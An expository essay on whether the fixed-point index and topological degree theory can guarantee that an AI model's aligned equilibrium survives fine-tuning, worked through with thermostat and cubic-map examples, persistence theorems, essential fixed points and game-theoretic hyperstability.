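# Do topological invariants guarantee that aligned behavior survives fine-tuning?

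## What it would mean for an aligned equilibrium to survive fine-tuning

Mathematicians assign an integer called the fixed-point index to the equilibria of a map. The index comes from topology, the study of properties that survive continuous deformation, and is used mainly to prove that an equilibrium still exists after the map has changed somewhat. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers give a model that behavior mostly through training. They or their customers often fine-tune the model afterwards, which means training it further, for example on medical records or a company's own code. Fine-tuning can damage what the earlier training achieved. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out that developers certify a model as aligned by running a fixed set of probes on its current version, although deployed models keep changing.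 They also point out that fine-tuning on a few examples, even harmless ones, can erase the safeguards.

A proof that aligned behavior survives fine-tuning would therefore be useful. If aligned behavior were an equilibrium of some map, and fine-tuning changed that map only gradually, we might be able to use the index to prove that the behavior survives. Whether that argument works depends on what "equilibrium", "map" and "survive" mean in a real system.

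### A heated house

Suppose that a house with an indoor temperature of T degrees Celsius will be at aT + b degrees an hour later. The rule f(T) = aT + b is a map, which takes each state (here, a temperature) to the next one. A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state x that the map sends to itself, so that f(x) = x. If a = 0.5 and b = 10, the equilibrium is 20 degrees. A house that starts at 16 degrees warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5, and keeps getting closer to 20. The numbers a and b are the map's parameters. They represent the insulation, the heater and the weather, and changing them changes the map. A change is continuous if the parameters vary without jumps.

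A neural network is also a formula with parameters, often billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to improve the output on a set of examples. Fine-tuning is a further round of these steps, like continuing to adjust a and b in a house that already works.

Suppose the residents want the house between 18 and 22 degrees. This range represents the aligned region, the set of states or behaviors that count as aligned. New parameters can fail to keep the house in this range in several ways. If b rises to 12, the house still has an equilibrium, but at 24 degrees. With a = 1 and b = 1, it has no equilibrium and warms by a degree every hour. With a = 2 and b = −20, the equilibrium is again 20 degrees, but a house at 21 degrees moves away from it, to 22, 24 and then 28 degrees. Finally, settings that give an equilibrium of 20 degrees on a mild day give one of 12 on a freezing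 night, when b drops to 6.

### Which map?

A language model has no single map whose fixed points are "its behavior". At least three maps are candidates, and fine-tuning affects each differently.

One map acts on the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An ordinary language model passes this state through each of its layers once, so nothing iterates and there is no equilibrium. A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly. A deep equilibrium model uses a solver to look for a state that a learned layer leaves unchanged, and reads its output from that state. In practice, looped models often settle. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of them on 256 grade-school mathematics problems and measured how far the internal state was from the value it reached after 128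 loops. Three of the models converged quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Fine-tuning changes the parameters of the repeated block, which changes the map for every prompt. The equilibrium is a list of numbers, so whether it counts as aligned depends on the text the model goes on to produce from it. Since these models write word by word, a long answer involves a series of equilibria.

In a revision loop, or self-refinement loop, the model receives a draft and returns a revised draft, which becomes the next input. This defines a map from text to text, and a fixed point is a draft that the model returns unchanged. People can read and judge fixed points directly, which makes the aligned region easier to describe than for internal states. Fine-tuning changes the map by changing how the model revises. Text is discrete, so a theorem about continuous maps would have to work with the probabilities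 of texts.

Training is also a map, and its states are the model's parameters. Write θ for the full list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. In its simplest form, a training step sends θ to θ − δ∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and δ is a small step size. The fixed points are the parameters at which the gradient is zero, so a training step leaves them unchanged. Fine-tuning uses a different loss on different examples, so it replaces the map itself and takes the old parameters as the starting state. In the other two cases, it slightly changes the parameters of a map. A fixed point under the old loss therefore need not be one under the new loss. However, a single θ determines how the model responds to every prompt, so an aligned region in this space covers the model's behavior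 on all of them.

### The guarantee

The claim that one would like to prove is that, for every fine-tuning run in a stated class, the system's behavior stays in a stated aligned region. In symbols, let C be the class of runs, P the set of relevant prompts and A the aligned region, all fixed before fine-tuning begins. Let R(θ) be the parameters that a run R produces from θ, and B(θ, p) the behavior into which the system settles on prompt p. The guarantee is then

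B(R(θ), p) ∈ A for every R in C and every p in P.

The choice of C matters as much as the proof. If C contains every possible run, the claim fails, because someone with unlimited freedom to train a model can teach it to do the opposite of what its developers wanted. A workable class might contain all runs that move the parameters by less than some distance, or all runs of limited length on data that has passed a filter. P also cannot be the set of all conceivable inputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) uses degree theory, the mathematics behind the index, to prove that in many common architectures every output, including harmful ones, is produced by some input. Finally, A must be fixed in advance, because the guarantee is empty if evaluators can redraw A after seeing the fine-tuned model.

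For a system whose behavior comes from an equilibrium, the guarantee needs four things after every run in C:

- An equilibrium still exists. The house with a = 1 and b = 1 fails at this point.
- It is still aligned, as the equilibrium at 24 degrees was not.
- The system still reaches it from the state in which it actually starts. The backwards thermostat has a perfectly comfortable equilibrium that the house never finds.
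- All of this holds for every prompt in P, as it has to hold for the house in all weathers.

The index can show that an equilibrium exists. If mathematicians can compute it for a region wholly inside A, it can also show that at least one equilibrium there is aligned, though others may lie outside. It does not show whether the system reaches the aligned one. Each prompt also gives the internal-state map a different form, so a proof for one prompt does not carry over to the next without further argument. Results from looped models are a mild reason for caution here. Blayney and colleagues report that the vast majority of tokens, the word fragments these models read and write, reach a fixed point, but a few show other long-run behavior.

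### Fixed points in agent foundations

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of idealized agents, often with unlimited computing power, and fixed points appear throughout it. An agent that predicts itself, or predicts others who are predicting it, needs a prediction that matches the behavior it leads to. Such a prediction is a fixed point, a solution to an equation of the form x = f(x). Scott Garrabrant has told newcomers to the field to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems, and his 2018 sequence *Fixed Points* collects about thirty exercises, a discussion and examples of research.

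Garrabrant divides fixed-point theorems into topological, diagonal and iterative ones. By Brouwer's theorem, the central topological example, every continuous map from a compact convex set (roughly, a closed and bounded shape without dents or holes) to itself has a fixed point. On the interval from 0 to 1, if f(0) is above 0 and f(1) is below 1, the graph of f has to cross the line y = x somewhere. This argument isn't enough to determine where the graph crosses or how many times. Diagonal theorems get their fixed points from self-reference. Define g(x) = f(x(x)), where x is the code of a function and x(x) is the result of running it on itself. Then g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a diagonal theorem. Iterative theorems find the fixed point by applying the map repeatedly. By Banach's theorem, the best known of these, a contraction (a map that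 shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor below 1) has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. The house with a = 0.5 is a contraction.

Like Brouwer's theorem, the index guarantees only that a fixed point exists. Banach's theorem also guarantees that iterating the map reaches it, but assumes much more about the map. Garrabrant acknowledges the limitations of existence results like Brouwer's. A topological theorem proves that Nash equilibria exist, meaning states of a game in which no player gains by switching strategy alone, but they are not unique, they are hard to compute, and the theorem offers no principled way to choose between them.

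The field's best-known use of such a theorem is the reflective oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two programs playing Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each program can read the other's code and predict its move exactly, no pair of definite moves is consistent. They resolve this with an oracle that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" and may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that answers yes half the time is consistent with this program, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half.

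To prove that one oracle can be consistent for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues consider every possible assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs. Each assignment has a set of assignments that would be correct responses to it. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets, and its infinite-dimensional version guarantees that some assignment is a correct response to itself. More recently, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that hold consistent beliefs about one another, and about themselves, in games whose rules they do not know.

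A fixed point of this kind is a consistent set of answers, not a state that some process returns to after a disturbance, and the proof involves no disturbance. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that every Nash equilibrium of the games they model corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the existence of an oracle again doesn't determine which equilibrium results.

Agent foundations has its own question about persistence, called tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. It proves, for example, that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once by expected utility does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy, provided that utility depends only on outward behavior. This is about as close as the field comes to a theorem that aligned dispositions last, but it concerns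 changes that the agent chooses. In fine-tuning, someone else chooses the data and runs the updates, so a model can change even if it has no motive to. The question about the index arises because researchers who want safety properties to persist, and who already use topology to prove existence, have an obvious reason to try a topological theorem about persistence.

### What mathematicians have proved so far

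As of early December 2026, no published theorem appears to apply the fixed-point index to alignment under fine-tuning. Informal essays describe attractors and stable regions among models but contain no proof. However, mathematicians have begun to apply degree theory to learning systems.

The nearest result concerns neural networks that control machines. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, study a controller that keeps learning from the physical system it steers, so that each changes the other. For controller parameters θ, let G(θ) be the gradient of the loss, averaged over the states that the system visits in the long run under that same controller. Learning is at rest where G(θ) = 0. Galatolo and Lippi take a bounded region of parameters and prove that it contains such a point if G is nonzero everywhere on the boundary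 and its degree, a signed count of the zeros inside, is not zero. They also say how much change the conclusion tolerates. If a reference field G₀ has nonzero degree, then G has the same degree as long as, on the boundary,

largest ‖G − G₀‖ < smallest ‖G₀‖.

To apply this to alignment, one would let G₀ describe the original training and G the fine-tuning, and choose a region in which all parameters give aligned behavior. Choosing that region is the difficult step, as the paper's result on weight decay shows. Weight decay, which is routine in training, pulls every parameter toward zero and gives degree one on any large enough ball where it outweighs the rest of the gradient. This holds whatever behavior is being trained, so a run that trains a model to give harmful answers could pass the same test. The degree also does not establish that learning converges to the equilibrium. Galatolo and Lippi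 prove local convergence separately, from a condition on eigenvalues and for small learning rates. Their theory covers averaged gradients, not the randomly sampled gradients of ordinary training, and in the example they verify in full, only the network's output weights adapt.

Liu (2026), in *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits*, obtains a similar certificate for the loss of a general network. When the gradient is nonzero on a region's boundary, a version of the degree that accounts for the network's symmetries can prove that the region contains a point of zero gradient. Such a point may be a saddle, which training typically leaves, and the theorem does not establish how the network behaves there. For internal states, *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) uses the degree to get a stronger result by assuming that every fixed point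 of the recurrent network is stable. All fixed points then have the same sign in the signed count, so none cancel, and a count of +1 or −1 means there is exactly one fixed point. Without the stability assumption, the same count would prove only that at least one exists.

Other topological work on training tracks quantities that have no fixed relation to behavior. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, by Yang, Poggio and colleagues, proves that training below a critical learning rate preserves key topological properties of the distribution of a network's neurons. Yet a network could keep those properties while learning to answer a dangerous request. By contrast, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) finds that the topology of internal representations does change, with an early burst of reorganization during alignment fine-tuning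 in all the models it examines.

Other parts of mathematics have also produced negative theorems. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes one titled "No Path Through the Safe Set". It draws on transversality, the theory of how curves and surfaces typically cross or miss each other. The paper takes a key consequence of that theory as an axiom, so the theorem applies to real sets of safe parameters only if they satisfy the axiom. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, from computability theory, to prove that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program with a given property and decide whether the property will hold after the program's next self-modification. This rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular system and a restricted class of changes, which is all the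 guarantee requires.

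## The fixed-point index and the theorem on surviving equilibria

The persistence theorem for the fixed-point index is restricted in this way. For a given map f and a given region of states, it covers every map that differs from f by less than a certain amount on the region's boundary. Stating the theorem requires a count of fixed points that stays the same under small changes to the map.

### Counting crossings

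When the states lie on a line, as temperatures do, the fixed points of f are the places where its graph meets the diagonal y = x. A small change to f can change how many there are. If the graph dips just below the diagonal and comes back, a small upward shift lifts the dip above the diagonal and removes two fixed points. A small downward shift can create two. But in both cases the graph crosses the diagonal downward at one of the two points and upward at the other, so a count that gives the two directions opposite signs stays the same.

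The fixed-point index is this signed count. A fixed point has index +1 if the graph passes from above the diagonal to below it as x increases, and −1 if it passes from below to above. The index is 0 if the graph touches the diagonal and turns back. The index of an interval is the sum of the indices of the fixed points inside it. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, illustrates the idea with a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 that crosses the diagonal three times, with indices +1, −1 and +1.

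If the slope f′ at a fixed point is not 1, the index is the sign of 1 − f′. In the heated house the slope is a, so the equilibrium at 20 degrees has index +1 when a = 0.5 and index −1 with the backwards setting a = 2.

The index of an interval depends only on what f does at the two ends. If the graph is above the diagonal at the left end and below it at the right end, the indices of the crossings inside add up to +1, however many crossings there are. If it is below at the left and above at the right, they add up to −1. If it is on the same side at both ends, they add up to 0. In every dimension, the behavior of f on the boundary of a region determines the index of the region.

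### Arrows and determinants

A map of the plane has no "above" and "below", so the index has to be defined differently. Each point x has an arrow x − f(x), whose length is zero exactly when x is a fixed point. For a region U bounded by a closed curve with no fixed points on it, the index of f on U is the winding number of this arrow. The winding number is the number of full turns the arrow makes as x moves once counterclockwise around the curve, with clockwise turns counted as negative.

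If f halves every vector, the arrow x − f(x) is x/2. As x moves counterclockwise around a circle centered at the origin, the arrow always points outward and makes one counterclockwise turn, so the index is +1. If f halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, the arrow at (x₁, x₂) is (x₁/2, −x₂). As x moves counterclockwise from the eastern side of the circle, the arrow points east, then south, west and north, making one clockwise turn, so the index is −1.

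A single fixed point can also have a larger index. *An introduction to topological degree in Euclidean spaces* (Benevieri, Furi and colleagues, 2023) treats points of the plane as complex numbers and considers the map that sends z to zⁿ. This map takes every nonzero value n times, always with a positive sign, so its degree is n. The arrow of the map f(z) = z − zⁿ is zⁿ, so f has a fixed point of index n at the origin. Adding any small nonzero constant to f splits this point into n fixed points of index +1 each.

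In higher dimensions the most practical formula uses derivatives. Let Df be the matrix of partial derivatives of f at a fixed point x*, and let I be the identity matrix. Near x*, the arrow x − f(x) is approximately (I − Df)(x − x*). Mathematicians call the fixed point regular if the determinant of I − Df is not zero, and the index of a regular fixed point is

sign of det(I − Df).

On a line, the index is the sign of 1 − f′. For the map that halves one coordinate and doubles the other, I − Df has 0.5 and −1 on its diagonal. Its determinant is −0.5, so the index is −1, which agrees with the clockwise turn.

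Some maps have fixed points that are not regular, or whole curves of fixed points, and some are continuous but not differentiable. Benevieri and colleagues handle these cases by replacing the map with a nearby smooth one whose fixed points in U are all regular, and adding up the signs at those points. They prove that every sufficiently close replacement gives the same total. Formally, they define the degree of a map at a target value, and the index of f on U is the degree of x − f(x) at zero.

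Jean Mawhin's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Brouwer degree* traces the idea to Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1837 study of the winding number. Leopold Kronecker generalized it to smooth functions of any number of variables in 1869. Between 1910 and 1912, L. E. J. Brouwer and Jacques Hadamard extended it to continuous maps, which made it a tool of topology.

### The axioms, and why a nonzero index forces a fixed point

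Write ind(f, U) for the index of f on a region U with no fixed points on its boundary. McLennan's 2016 paper gives three axioms for it:

- Normalization: if f is constant and its value lies in U, then ind(f, U) = 1.
- Additivity: if separate parts of U together contain all the fixed points in U, then ind(f, U) is the sum of the indices of the parts.
- Continuity: every map sufficiently close to f has the same index on U as f does.

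Only one integer-valued function satisfies these requirements. Staecker (2018), in *On the uniqueness of the coincidence index on orientable differentiable manifolds*, credits the result to Furi, Pera and Spadini, who use homotopy invariance in place of continuity. Homotopy invariance means that the index stays constant while a map deforms continuously, as long as no fixed point touches the boundary. McLennan (1988), in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, explains that the two axioms are equivalent in well-behaved settings. Because the function is unique, the crossings, the winding number and the determinant must agree wherever more than one applies, so one can use whichever is easiest to compute.

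Additivity alone implies that f has a fixed point in U whenever ind(f, U) is nonzero. If f has no fixed point in U, then the empty set ∅ contains all the fixed points in U, so ind(f, U) = ind(f, ∅). Two copies of the empty set are disjoint and also contain all the fixed points, so ind(f, U) = ind(f, ∅) + ind(f, ∅). The index therefore equals twice itself, which means ind(f, U) = 0.

A region of index 0 can still contain fixed points, because their signs can cancel. It can contain any even number of regular fixed points, as long as half are positive and half are negative.

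### The persistence theorem

Let U be a bounded open region and ∂U its boundary. Let f be continuous on both, with no fixed point on ∂U. The boundary margin is

m = the smallest value of ‖x − f(x)‖ for x on ∂U,

the shortest distance that f moves any state on the boundary. It is greater than zero, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum, and a minimum of zero would be a fixed point on the boundary.

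**Theorem.** Let g be another continuous map with ‖g(x) − f(x)‖ < m for every x on ∂U. Then ind(g, U) = ind(f, U), and if this integer is not zero, g has a fixed point in U.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Connect the two maps by a straight line. For each t from 0 to 1, let hₜ(x) = (1 − t)f(x) + t·g(x). This is a homotopy, a continuous deformation that starts at f and ends at g.
2. Check the boundary. For x on ∂U, x − hₜ(x) = (x − f(x)) − t(g(x) − f(x)). The first term has length at least m and the second has length less than m, so they cannot cancel. No hₜ has a fixed point on ∂U.
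3. Follow the index. Since the boundary stays clear, ind(hₜ, U) exists for every t. By the continuity axiom, it does not change when t changes slightly. An integer that cannot change over any short stretch of t cannot change between t = 0 and t = 1, so f and g have the same index.
4. If that index is not zero, additivity gives g a fixed point in U.

Benevieri and colleagues use the same straight-line argument to show that their replacement procedure always gives the same degree. The condition that Galatolo and Lippi place on their two gradient fields is the same inequality, applied to zeros of a gradient.

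In the heated-house example, U is the comfortable range from 18 to 22 degrees, with a = 0.5 and b = 10. The map sends 18 to 19 and 22 to 21, so the margin is 1 degree. If b rises to 10.9, f changes by 0.9 everywhere and the equilibrium moves to 21.8 degrees, which is still inside U. At b = 11, the equilibrium reaches 22 degrees, the edge of U. The earlier change to b = 12, which put the equilibrium at 24 degrees, was twice the margin.

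The theorem gives a sufficient condition for survival, so an equilibrium may or may not survive a change larger than the margin. With a = 2 and b = −20, the new map differs from the old one by 3 degrees at both ends of the range, yet the house still has an equilibrium at 20, though the index has switched from +1 to −1.

The theorem suits fine-tuning well for two reasons. First, it restricts changes to the map only on the boundary of U, not inside it, so g may behave quite differently from f in the interior. Second, its conclusion depends only on how far apart f and g are on ∂U, so fine-tuning can take any route from f to g, including one with jumps, noise and detours. The proof uses the straight line in step 1, but fine-tuning need not follow it.

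Suppose U lies inside the aligned region, f has a nonzero index on U, and every fine-tuning run in the class C changes f by less than m on ∂U. Then an aligned equilibrium still exists after every such run for the prompt that defines f, though the system may not reach it.

### An example with three equilibria

The house has only one equilibrium at a time, which hides the most important way of losing one. Consider instead

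f(x) = x − 5(x − 0.2)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.8)

on the interval from 0 to 1. Its values there stay between about 0.199 and 0.801, so f maps the interval into itself. The fixed points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Let 0.2 be the aligned state. The slopes at the three points are 0.1, 1.45 and 0.1, so 1 − f′ is 0.9, −0.45 and 0.9, and the indices are +1, −1 and +1.

The interval U from 0.1 to 0.327 contains only the fixed point 0.2, so its index is +1. The map f moves the state up by 0.14 at 0.1 and down by about 0.052 at 0.327. The margin is the smaller of these distances, about 0.052, and every continuous map that differs from f by less than the margin at both ends has a fixed point in U.

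Now let fine-tuning add a constant to f, which shifts the whole graph upward.

| Shift | Fixed points | Indices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.03 | 0.242, 0.429, 0.829 | +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.05 | 0.3, 0.355, 0.845 | +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.06 | 0.852 | +1 |

As the shift grows, the aligned equilibrium and the middle one approach each other. At a shift of about 0.052 they meet at 0.327, where the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it. A larger shift lifts the graph above the diagonal there, and both equilibria disappear. At a shift of 0.06, the only equilibrium left is near 0.852, far from where the aligned one was. The total index stays +1 throughout.

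Someone tracking only the position of the aligned equilibrium would see it move from 0.2 to 0.3 as the shift rose to 0.05, then vanish when the shift rose by another 0.01. The margin gives the point of failure in advance, because it is computed from the original map alone.

The margin is a worst case over all directions of change. If the shift is downward by 0.06, the middle equilibrium merges with the one at 0.8 and both vanish, while the aligned equilibrium moves only to 0.148. A guarantee for an unknown fine-tuning run has to use the worst case, but if we knew that a class of runs pushed only downward, we could tolerate a much larger shift.

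### The index of the whole state space

The theorem's hypothesis is easy to satisfy when the region is the set of all possible states. But the theorem then guarantees only that some equilibrium exists after fine-tuning, not that the equilibrium is aligned.

Suppose that the state space is a ball and that f is any continuous map from the ball to itself. Let c be the center, and contract f toward it with hₜ(x) = (1 − t)f(x) + t·c. Every hₜ also maps the ball to itself, because a point between two points of a ball lies in the ball. For t above 0, hₜ sends every state strictly inside the ball, so no state on its surface is fixed. At t = 1 the map is constant with value c, and normalization gives it an index of 1. The index does not change along the way, so f has index +1 too. (If f itself happens to fix a point on the surface, mathematicians treat the ball as the whole space, with no boundary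 for a fixed point to cross, and the result is the same.)

This proves Brouwer's theorem, since an index of +1 forces a fixed point. It also shows that the total index cannot distinguish one system from another. The cubic map, the constant map that sends every state to 0.2, and the constant map that sends every state to 0.8 all have total index +1, although the last one's only equilibrium is misaligned. The total is +1 both before and after fine-tuning, whatever the training data contained.

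The total index does constrain how equilibria appear and disappear. If all equilibria are regular, those with index +1 outnumber those with index −1 by exactly one, so the total number of equilibria is odd. In the cubic example, an upward shift could remove two equilibria but never all three.

The value +1 depends on the shape of the space. A small rotation of a circle, for example, has no fixed points, so its total index is 0. McLennan's 1988 survey extends the argument for the ball to any reasonably regular compact space that can shrink continuously to a point within itself, a class that includes every compact convex set.

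### How large a region to choose

All the information about alignment therefore comes from the choice of U. A smaller region locates the surviving equilibrium more precisely, but it usually has a smaller margin. For the cubic map:

| Region | Index | Margin | Where an equilibrium must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 to 0.21 | +1 | 0.009 | very near 0.2 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | +1 | 0.034 | near 0.2 |
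| 0.1 to 0.327 | +1 | 0.052 | between 0.1 and 0.327 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.040 | nowhere |
| 0 to 1 | +1 | 0.4 | anywhere |

For a small ball around a regular fixed point, the margin is roughly proportional to the radius. The factor here is about 0.9, since 1 − f′ = 0.9. In several dimensions, it is the smallest length that I − Df gives to a unit vector. This factor is close to zero when the map barely moves states displaced from the equilibrium in some direction, and then the margin is small even for a fairly large ball. For a contraction with factor L, the margin of a ball of radius r around the fixed point is at least (1 − L)r, however large r is. The house has L = 0.5, and its range extends 2 degrees to each side of the equilibrium, which gives the margin of 1 degree found above.

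In the cubic example, no choice of interval gives both a margin above 0.052 and an informative conclusion. Any interval that contains 0.2 but not 0.5 has its right end between them, where the map moves states by at most 0.052. If the interval grows to include 0.5, the index falls to 0. If it grows further to include 0.8, the index returns to +1 and the margin can rise to 0.4, but the surviving equilibrium may then be the misaligned one.

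A stricter definition of alignment also lowers the margin. If only states up to 0.25 count as aligned, the largest available margin is 0.034. If states up to 0.4 count, the region with the largest margin still ends at 0.327, because the map moves the state 0.4 by only 0.04. The boundary should run through states that the map moves far, and those need not lie at the edge of the aligned region. On a line, finding the smallest movement on the boundary means checking two points. In a space of many dimensions, the boundary is a surface, and the same computation is hard for a real network.

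Edelsbrunner, Morozov and Patel (2011), in *Quantifying Transversality by Measuring the Robustness of Intersections*, reverse the calculation by fixing a size of change r and finding which intersections survive every change of up to that size. For fixed points, only states with ‖x − f(x)‖ ≤ r can become fixed. With r = 0.05, these states form three separate intervals for the cubic map, from 0.155 to 0.3, from 0.355 to 0.645, and from 0.7 to 0.845. Any continuous map within 0.05 of f has at least one fixed point in each interval and none elsewhere. At r = 0.052 the intervals join. With r = 0.06 there is a single interval, from 0.148 to 0.852, and it is only certain to contain at least one fixed point.

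The paper's example is a curve that crosses a horizontal line four times, with humps of different heights between the crossings. Once r exceeds the height of the smallest hump, some change of size r can remove the two crossings beside it, so only two of the four are certain to survive. When r passes the height of the next hump, the pieces merge again, but two crossings are still certain to survive. Once r exceeds the height of the largest hump, no crossings are certain to survive. All four survive infinitesimal changes, so they would be equally robust under a purely qualitative test.

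### Essential fixed points

The mathematics of surviving fixed points began in 1950 with a qualitative test by M. K. Fort. He called a fixed point p of a map f essential if, for every neighborhood of p, all maps sufficiently close to f have a fixed point in that neighborhood. By the persistence theorem, an isolated fixed point with a nonzero index is essential, because every small ball around it has a positive margin.

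Fixed points that are essential in this sense are common. *Essential Fixed Points of Functions and Multifunctions* (Del Prete, Naimpally and di Iorio, 1999) cites Fort's proof that maps whose fixed points are all essential form a residual set, which roughly means that they are typical among continuous maps. The claim that an aligned equilibrium survives all sufficiently small changes is therefore weak, since it holds for almost any equilibrium one is likely to meet, aligned or not. The important quantity is the size of the change that the equilibrium survives.

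Some maps have no essential fixed points. Kinoshita (1952), in *On Essential Components of the Set of Fixed Points*, gives the example of the identity map on the interval from 0 to 1. It leaves every state unchanged, so every state is a fixed point. But pulling all states very slightly toward 0 leaves 0 as the only fixed point, and pulling them slightly toward 1 leaves only 1, so no fixed point survives both changes.

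Kinoshita's remedy was to consider components, the largest connected pieces of the set of fixed points. A component is essential if every map close enough to f has a fixed point near it. Kinoshita proved that every continuous map from a ball or cube to itself has at least one essential component, even for a cube with infinitely many dimensions. If no component were essential, then for each one, some arbitrarily small change to f would remove every nearby fixed point. Finitely many non-overlapping neighborhoods cover all the components, so one could blend the corresponding changes into a single map close to f with no fixed points, which is impossible on a cube. Like the total index, this result guarantees that some fixed point survives but does not determine whether it is aligned.

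In an example from McLennan's 1988 survey, f(x) equals 1/3 for x below 1/3, x for x between 1/3 and 2/3, and 2/3 for x above 2/3. Every state from 1/3 to 2/3 is a fixed point, and together these states form a component with index +1, so the component is essential. Yet for any state in the component, there are maps arbitrarily close to f whose only fixed point is that state. If the aligned region covered just the lower half of the component, an arbitrarily small change could leave the system with a single, misaligned equilibrium. The index of the aligned part is undefined, because its boundary contains fixed points and the margin there is zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to a system that leaves a broad range of states unchanged, some aligned and some not.

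The survey also gives a converse, which it credits in essence to O'Neill's work of 1953. For maps on compact convex sets and on smooth compact spaces, a connected set of fixed points that is isolated from all others and has index 0 is never essential, meaning that some maps arbitrarily close to f have no fixed points near it. The touching point at 0.327 in the cubic example is of this type. So if every continuous change to the map is allowed, an isolated connected set of fixed points survives small changes exactly when its index is nonzero.

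McLennan proves a stronger result in two or more dimensions. If a connected set of fixed points is isolated and lies away from the edge of the space, an arbitrarily small change to f can leave only a finite number of those points fixed. These can be any points in the set, with any signs that add up to the set's index. The index therefore guarantees nothing about the number or position of equilibria within the set beyond what that sum requires.

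### Hyperstable equilibria in games

The most developed application is in game theory. In a finite game, each player has a finite list of strategies and may choose among them at random. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of a map that shifts each player's probabilities toward strategies with higher payoffs, and they form finitely many connected components. The space of possible probabilities is convex, so the indices of the components add up to +1, as for the ball.

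Economists never know payoffs exactly, so they want predictions that survive small errors in them. They also want predictions that do not depend on how they write the game down. Adding a redundant strategy, such as "toss a coin between the first two", does not change what the players can achieve. Two games are equivalent if removing all redundant strategies makes them the same. Kohlberg and Mertens introduced hyperstability in 1986. In *Characterization of Hyperstability*, Govindan and Wilson call a set of equilibria hyperstable if, for every distance, however small, there is a single positive δ such that changing the payoffs of any equivalent game by at most δ leaves an equilibrium within that distance of the set. They prove that a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero.

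The first half of the proof requires a margin expressed in payoffs. Let U be a region around the component with no other equilibria in it or on its boundary. At every point of the boundary, some player could gain by switching strategy, since otherwise that point would be an equilibrium. Take the largest such gain at each boundary point, and let δ̄ be the smallest of these over the whole boundary. If every payoff changes by less than δ̄/2, the better strategy loses less than δ̄/2 and the current one gains less than δ̄/2, so the player still prefers to switch. No equilibrium therefore appears on the boundary, and the index stays the same. If the index is nonzero, an equilibrium survives in U. Adding redundant strategies does not change δ̄, so the same bound works for every equivalent game.

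Suppose, for example, that two drivers each choose left or right and receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The equilibria are both left, both right, and both tossing a coin, with indices +1, +1 and −1. Let U contain all strategies in which each driver chooses right with probability below 1/4. The smallest gap on the edge of U occurs when both choose right with probability exactly 1/4. Each then expects 0.625 and could get 0.75 by always choosing left, so δ̄ is 0.125. Payoff changes below 0.0625 therefore leave an equilibrium in U. This margin is correct but understates the true tolerance by a factor of eight, since left remains the best response to left until changes reach 0.5.

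The second half of the theorem is harder to prove, because changing payoffs can change the map only in limited ways. Given a component with index 0, Govindan and Wilson first find a small adjustment to the payoffs that would remove all equilibria near the component. The adjustment varies from one combination of strategies to another in a way that a game's payoffs cannot, so Govindan and Wilson add many redundant strategies, spread finely over the space of strategies, and give each slightly different payoffs. The enlarged game approximates the adjustment and has no equilibria near the component.

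The equivalence fails without the redundant strategies. In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2024) discuss an example by Hauk and Hurkens in which a component has index 0 but survives all small changes to the payoffs of the original game. Pahl and Pimienta also study a weaker requirement, under which the tolerated size of change may differ from one equivalent game to another. Govindan and Wilson, as well as Hauk and Hurkens, conjectured that a nonzero index also characterizes this weaker property. Pahl and Pimienta prove the conjecture for two-player games with a tree of moves, except for special values of the payoffs. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) derives components with nonzero index from axioms about which equilibria a theory of rational play should select.

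Fine-tuning resembles the original game more than the enlarged one. It can change a network's map only in ways that the parameters allow, and a particular class of runs can make only some of those changes. An equilibrium with a nonzero index survives every continuous change smaller than its margin, so it survives any fine-tuning run that stays within that margin. An index of 0 does not show that fine-tuning can destroy the equilibrium, because no run in the class may be capable of the change that would remove it.

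## What a nonzero index leaves open about stability and location

An equilibrium that survives fine-tuning is useful only if the system settles there, and a nonzero index does not guarantee that. Suppose the heated house has an overreacting thermostat, with a = −2 and b = 60. The equilibrium is still 20 degrees, but a house at 21 degrees goes to 18, then 24, then 12, doubling its distance from 20 at each step. Since 1 − f′ = 3 is positive, the index is +1, the same as for the house with a = 0.5, which does settle at 20.

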